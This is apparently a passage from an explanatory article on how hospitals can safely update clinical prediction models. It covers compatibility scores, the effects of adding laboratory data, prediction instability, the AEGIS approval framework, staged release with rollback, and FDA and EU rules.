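Clinicians who know a system well have learned from experience which advice to follow and which to check. A corrected version may make fewer mistakes overall but make some of them where these clinicians no longer look for them.

### How a more accurate version can lead to worse decisions

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. She doesn't know this, so she may leave some of them out of a support programme they need.

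The researchers tested the idea with a game in which online workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Players who accepted Marvin's answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead have the correct answer worked out for them, but then they earned nothing for that object. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer would earn nothing on average. Players could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

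Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group of players, the remaining errors were all of a kind the players already knew, such as mistakes on small blue squares. For another group, Marvin began to make mistakes on objects it had previously got right. The first group did better than players who had no update, and the second did worse.

A player who knows exactly which 20 of 100 objects the old version gets wrong earns 80 × 4 cents, or $3.20. If the new version's 15 errors are all on objects she used to accept, and she doesn't notice, her earnings fall to 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents.

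The players weren't clinicians, and the researchers designed the task so that nobody could become good at it. A doctor can sometimes see for herself that advice is wrong, which should limit the harm from an update. But the players learned after every round whether they had been right, and their scores eventually settled again. A doctor may wait weeks for an outcome or never hear about it, so she could take much longer to discover the new version's weaknesses.

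### Calculating update compatibility

Bansal and colleagues turn update compatibility into a score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Suppose the old version is right on 85 of 100 cases and the new one is right on 90, but the new one gets 10 of those 85 wrong.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 75 | 10 | 85 |
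| Old version wrong | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Compatibility is 75/85, or 88%, which is the lowest score possible for versions with these accuracies, because every error the new version makes is on a case the old one got right. A different new version could also reach 90 by fixing five of the old version's errors and adding none, and its compatibility would be 100%.

Suppose a doctor has learned which 15 of 100 cases the old version gets wrong, so she follows its advice on the other 85 and works out the 15 herself. If she gets 12 of the 15 right, she and the system together get 97 right. If she works the same way after the first update, they get only 87 right, because the update is correct on just 75 of the 85 cases where she follows it, even though it is more accurate overall. After the second update, they still get 97 right, because it is correct on all 85.

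Bansal and colleagues also measured compatibility on real data. They trained models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, using 200 cases for the old versions and 5,000 for the new ones. The new versions always ranked cases better, but their compatibility with the old ones was only 40% to 76%. Both extremes came from predicting hospital deaths, where logistic regression scored 40% and a neural network scored 76%.

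The 40% figure probably depends on the cut-offs as well as the models. If the old version was right on 80 of 100 patients and the new one was right on only 40% of those 80, the new one could be right on at most 52 of the 100. A hospital would probably not release such a version without first changing its cut-off.

Developers can also train a new version to be compatible by adding a penalty:

training loss = L over all cases + λ × L over the cases the old version got right

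L is the usual penalty for poor predictions, and λ sets how much more a mistake counts when the old version got that case right. In the experiments, the researchers could raise compatibility somewhat with little loss of performance, but they lost more performance when they made compatibility very high.

### Compatibility for ranked patients

Many risk scores have no single cut-off. For example, surgeons may operate at different levels of risk, and an emergency department may see the highest-risk patients first. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, show that the case-based compatibility score can be misleading for such risk scores. In one of their examples, both versions rank patients perfectly, yet compatibility is 50%, 75% or 100% depending on the new version's cut-off.

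Their alternative uses the same pairs as the AUROC, each made up of a patient who had the outcome and one who did not:

Cᴿ = pairs both versions order correctly / pairs the old version ordered correctly

In another example, 11 patients form 30 pairs. The old version orders 26 correctly and the new one 28, but the new one gets one of the original 26 wrong, so Cᴿ is 25/26, or 96%. If the new version is at least as accurate as the old one, the lowest possible value is

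(old AUROC + new AUROC − 1) / old AUROC

which is 24/26, or 92%, in this example. A hospital should calculate this minimum before it judges a score. If an update raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.85, Cᴿ can't fall below 81%, so a score of 83% would be poor.

To train for compatibility, Ötles and colleagues combine two goals:

α × usual loss + (1 − α) × (1 − Cᴿ)

A smaller α gives more weight to compatibility. Because Cᴿ jumps when two patients swap places, training uses a smooth approximation based on the difference between their scores.

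The researchers tested this on a model that predicts death from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. Their method raised Cᴿ by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035) compared with standard ways of choosing an update, without a significant loss of AUROC. The updated model kept about 19 more pairs in the right order for every 1,000 that the old version ordered correctly than a model chosen in a standard way. No clinicians took part, so the study can't show whether a gain this size would change any decisions.

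### When an update adds laboratory results

An update can also give a model a new kind of data that only some patients have. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 78,475 emergency department visits. The original model used information from triage and vital-sign monitors to predict, three hours after arrival, whether a patient would be admitted. One update retrained it on the same inputs. Another added laboratory results, which 83% of visits had by then. Each version flagged the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk.

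| | Retrained on the old inputs | Laboratory results added | Laboratory results added, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted patients without results who were flagged | 18.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| All admitted patients who were flagged | 35.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| Flagged patients who were admitted | 80.2% | 85.8% | 85.0% |

The laboratory results improved the list overall. For each admitted patient without results who dropped off the list, about three admitted patients with results were added. But among the about 889 admitted patients without results in a test set, the number flagged fell from 167 to 38.

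Most of the loss came from the model learning that a patient without tests is probably at lower risk. This is often true, and the update improved calibration for these patients. About 23% of them were admitted, while the model predicted 34% after ordinary retraining and 27% after the update. The retrained model may therefore have flagged too many of them. But patients with results have already had some medical attention, so an early alert may matter most for those without. The researchers say this needs a prospective study.

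An update can be compatible with the old model among untested patients and still miss most of those who are admitted. In one experiment, the researchers kept the original model fixed and added a separate adjustment based on laboratory data. Patients without laboratory results stayed in exactly the same order among themselves, but the list caught only 7.3% of those admitted, because patients with results had moved above them.

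Separate thresholds worked much better. With this approach, the hospital keeps the new scores but gives patients without laboratory results the same share of alerts they would have had after ordinary retraining. At a second hospital, the share of admitted patients without results who were flagged was 22.6% after retraining, 4.9% when laboratory data were added and 22.4% with separate thresholds. For intensive care or death at the first hospital, with a top-5% list, the thresholds recovered only part of the loss. The corresponding shares were 30.7%, 22.7% and 27.8%. The thresholds also left a small gap for Black patients at the first hospital, where 11.7% of those admitted without results were flagged, compared with 14.2% after retraining.

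The study used past records, so it shows missed alerts but not whether patients were harmed. Admission is also partly a doctor's decision, and she may order tests because she already plans to admit the patient. The results for intensive care or death are in the same direction but are based on far fewer patients.

### Patients whose predictions keep changing

Even an update with no new inputs can change individual predictions. Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) found in *Instability in clinical risk prediction models using deep learning* that training the same model repeatedly on the same data could give individual patients significantly different results. A hospital can estimate this effect by training the new version twice and measuring how often the two copies' predictions differ.

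*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) followed such changes through a series of updates. The model predicted which weeks would include repeated episodes of very high blood sugar for 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The researchers split the data into six periods and compared four ways of updating the model. The table shows ranges of averages across analyses by sex, age, parents' education and income. Arbitrariness measures how much predictions vary between retrained copies of the model.

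| Update method | AUROC | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.59–0.62 | 0.10–0.11 |
| Latest period only | 0.60–0.61 | 0.11 |
| Random sample of all past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.09–0.10 |
| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.07–0.08 |

The random samples gave better predictions than a single period of about the same size. Using only the latest period therefore seems to weaken predictions because it covers a narrow range of patients and dates, as well as because it provides less data. This is a drawback of relying on recent data, which helps an order recommender adapt to new treatments.

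Predictions were less stable for some groups. Over the series of updates, they were unstable for 5.4% of patients from lower-income households, compared with 3.6% from higher-income ones, and for 4.2% of older children, compared with 1.3% of younger ones. The overall AUROC would not reveal these differences. But the model was weak, and a better one might be more stable for everyone, because weak models often put patients close to the cut-off, where small changes reverse the prediction.

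Bilionis and colleagues also conclude that using only the latest period's data consistently widened gaps between groups, but their averages don't fully support this. Although the age gap was wider with the latest period, the gap in sensitivity between boys and girls was narrower, at 13 percentage points compared with 16 with all past data.

### The case against compatibility

An exact copy of the old version would be 100% compatible but correct none of its errors. The formulas don't penalise a new version for fixing old errors, but training for compatibility can still reduce how many it fixes. Among patients without laboratory results, the ordinary update in the emergency-department study corrected 14.2% of the pairs that the old version had ordered wrongly. When Siddappa and colleagues added the loss function from Ötles and colleagues, that figure fell by 8.6 percentage points and the model's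 AUROC fell by 0.012.

A second problem is deciding which of the old model's answers count as correct. If the labels come from doctors' past decisions, the old model counts as correct each time it copied a bad habit. A corrected kidney model, for example, would lose compatibility whenever it recommended referring a Black patient earlier than doctors used to. Staff should therefore calculate compatibility with labels that follow current guidelines.

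The benefit of compatibility also fades as clinicians who know the old version learn the new one or leave. New clinicians have nothing to unlearn, but they have to work with any errors the hospital kept so that the system would stay familiar. Suppose an incompatible update causes five extra wrong decisions per 100 cases for two months, then prevents one per 100. With a steady caseload, it offsets the early harm after another ten months, so it's worth releasing if the hospital expects to use it for more than a year, even if the difficult period can't be shortened.

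A compatibility score is most useful for choosing between versions that are about equally accurate, and for finding new errors so that staff can warn clinicians about them. A hospital shouldn't keep a dangerous error to improve the score.

### A release procedure

No published trial seems to have compared ways of releasing an update to clinicians. The steps below follow from the studies above and the problems described in earlier sections.

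The hospital should start with silent running, in which both versions score the same live patients but clinicians see only the old version's advice. This shows whether the new version works with the hospital's data feeds and gives staff a list of cases on which the versions disagree. For the update from 85% to 90% in the table above, staff would need about 780 cases with known answers to have an 80% chance of confirming the improvement. If the update fixed five errors per 100 cases and introduced no new ones, about 160 would be enough.

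The old version's alerts can distort this comparison, because they prompt treatment and orders that affect the recorded outcomes. If an alert prevents a case, for example, a new version that didn't flag the patient appears to have been right. Doctors should therefore review a sample of the disagreements.

A language-model assistant also needs a fixed set of test cases, because its answers are harder to score on live patients. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an assistant called Hyperscribe, whose developers must run every changed version on the full set of test cases before release.

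Next, staff should compare the two versions for separate groups of patients, including those who lack any newly added data. For each group, they should count old errors fixed, new errors and patients flagged. A loss as large as the one in the emergency-department study would usually show up after about 75 admitted patients without results, or roughly 2,000 visits. Detecting smaller losses takes far more data. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) considers comparison methods that reach more conclusions but also make more errors.

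Clinicians then need a notice that tells them where their old habits will mislead them. For example, a doctor who trusts the system with elderly patients needs to know to check its predictions for patients over 80, which are less reliable than before, even if version 3 is more accurate overall. The notice should also explain any change in the scale. At Michigan, the alert threshold for the first Epic sepsis model was 6, while for the second a threshold of 14 caught 60% of sepsis cases. A nurse who had learned to worry at 6 would have needed to know about the change. The new errors that staff found during silent running make good practice cases, and a short test can show whether clinicians now catch them.

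A staged release starts with a few wards, ideally chosen at random, and compares clinicians' final decisions there with decisions on wards that still have the old version. The system's accuracy alone won't reveal the problem that Bansal and colleagues found. Doctors who work on several wards should have the same version on all of them, so that they don't have to remember two sets of weaknesses. The screen should show the version number.

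Finally, the hospital needs to be able to return to the old version. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed governance framework, keeps numbered versions of its rules and monitoring definitions, logs each change, and provides a way to reverse it. A hospital should store thresholds and input settings with each model, because running an old model with new settings creates an untested combination. It should also decide in advance who can reverse the release and under what conditions. Reverting makes clinicians who have begun to learn the new version change their habits again, and it may bring back the outdated advice that the update was meant to correct.

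### AEGIS and its four decisions

A hospital or maker can write some of these judgments down as fixed rules. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026, npj Digital Medicine) presents a framework that assigns each new version one of four decisions. The rules below come from a test of the framework on a sepsis model, and the researchers stress that the numbers are only illustrative.

| Decision | When it applied |
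|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity was below 65% |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity was below 66%, specificity was below 60%, or sensitivity was more than 1.5 points below the first version's |
| Conditional approval, with closer monitoring | The inputs had changed moderately |
| Approve | The version passed the other checks |

A separate alarm monitors the version already in use and goes off if that version performs too poorly on new data or if the inputs have changed drastically. If the alarm goes off and the replacement isn't good enough either, the hospital may have to shut the system down.

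Across 11 versions of the sepsis model, AEGIS produced all four decisions. The researchers had built several of the later test batches to trigger particular decisions, so this shows that the rules work as written. A fairer test measured whether AEGIS could detect a real difference between patients at two hospitals. At the chosen threshold, it detected none of the differences in batches of 100 patients, 11% in batches of 200 and all of them in batches of 500, with no false alarms. AEGIS monitors only the inputs for drift, so it would not directly detect a treatment that changes patients' risk.

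The sepsis test also reveals weaknesses in the rules. The eighth version had a sensitivity of 70.2% and went to clinical review because it fell short of the first version's 72.3%. The ninth was slightly worse, at 69.7%, but AEGIS approved it because an alarm about the version in use had made it easier to approve a replacement. There may be good reason to hurry in that situation, but a doctor should still review the replacement.

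AEGIS then approved the tenth version, although specificity had fallen from 95.6% to 85.6%. False alarms among patients without sepsis would have more than tripled, from 4.4% to 14.4%, which nurses would have noticed at once. Its rules compare each version's totals with fixed limits and don't count new errors on cases that the previous version got right. The update from 85% to 90% could pass the same way. Afdideh and colleagues suggest monitoring disagreement between versions in future, mainly to detect corrupted data, and a hospital could use the same comparison to measure compatibility.

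Fixed benchmarks can also be too strict. In a second test, on brain scans, AEGIS rejected a version that scored 0.707 on the fixed test set, below the released version's 0.742. The rejected version scored 0.931 on the newest scans, the highest result in the series. The batches may have differed in difficulty, but a test set that never changes will eventually favour models suited to past patients.

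### What regulators require

In the United States, a maker can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes to a device, how the maker will test them and their possible effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new submission for each. The FDA's August 2025 guidance explains the process but isn't binding law. A 2024 analysis that Bilionis and colleagues cite found reports of retraining after release for few authorised AI devices. Software that meets the exemption for decision support isn't a device, so it doesn't need a plan.

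Neither authorisation nor a plan replaces a hospital's own monitoring. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 adverse events reported to the FDA for AI devices. The review found that gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as a reportable event.

The European Union has no equivalent of the FDA's plans, according to Afdideh and colleagues. Its medical device law is still the main law for these systems, and the AI Act adds duties for high-risk ones, including monitoring after release, according to Newsbeast. The AI Act lets makers avoid a new assessment for changes they planned and documented in advance, but it is still unclear which other changes are "substantial" enough to need one. The high-risk duties will start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to a National Law Review article of July 2026, so a hospital should ask its vendor which date applies.

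*Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* argues that the American approach makes it easier to correct a model quickly, while the European one makes responsibility clearer. It recommends a compromise that would allow limited changes where the benefits are clear.

It is less certain whether a hospital that tunes a device itself counts as changing it. According to *ClinGuard*, a change control plan requires the maker to list the permitted changes to the model and its data before shipping. If that list includes training on local records, a hospital that follows the maker's procedure is probably using the device as authorised. A hospital that adjusts the weights its own way probably can't rely on the maker's plan. Setting an alert threshold seems less likely to count as a change if the maker's instructions allow it.

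The purpose of the tuning may also matter. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) says that, under European device law, correcting for drift and adapting a model to a new task have different balances of benefits and risks, even when the method is the same. Recalibrating a sepsis score to the local sepsis rate is therefore easier to defend than retraining it to predict kidney failure. Before tuning a regulated device, a hospital should ask the maker to confirm in writing which adjustments the authorisation covers, and get legal advice about any others.
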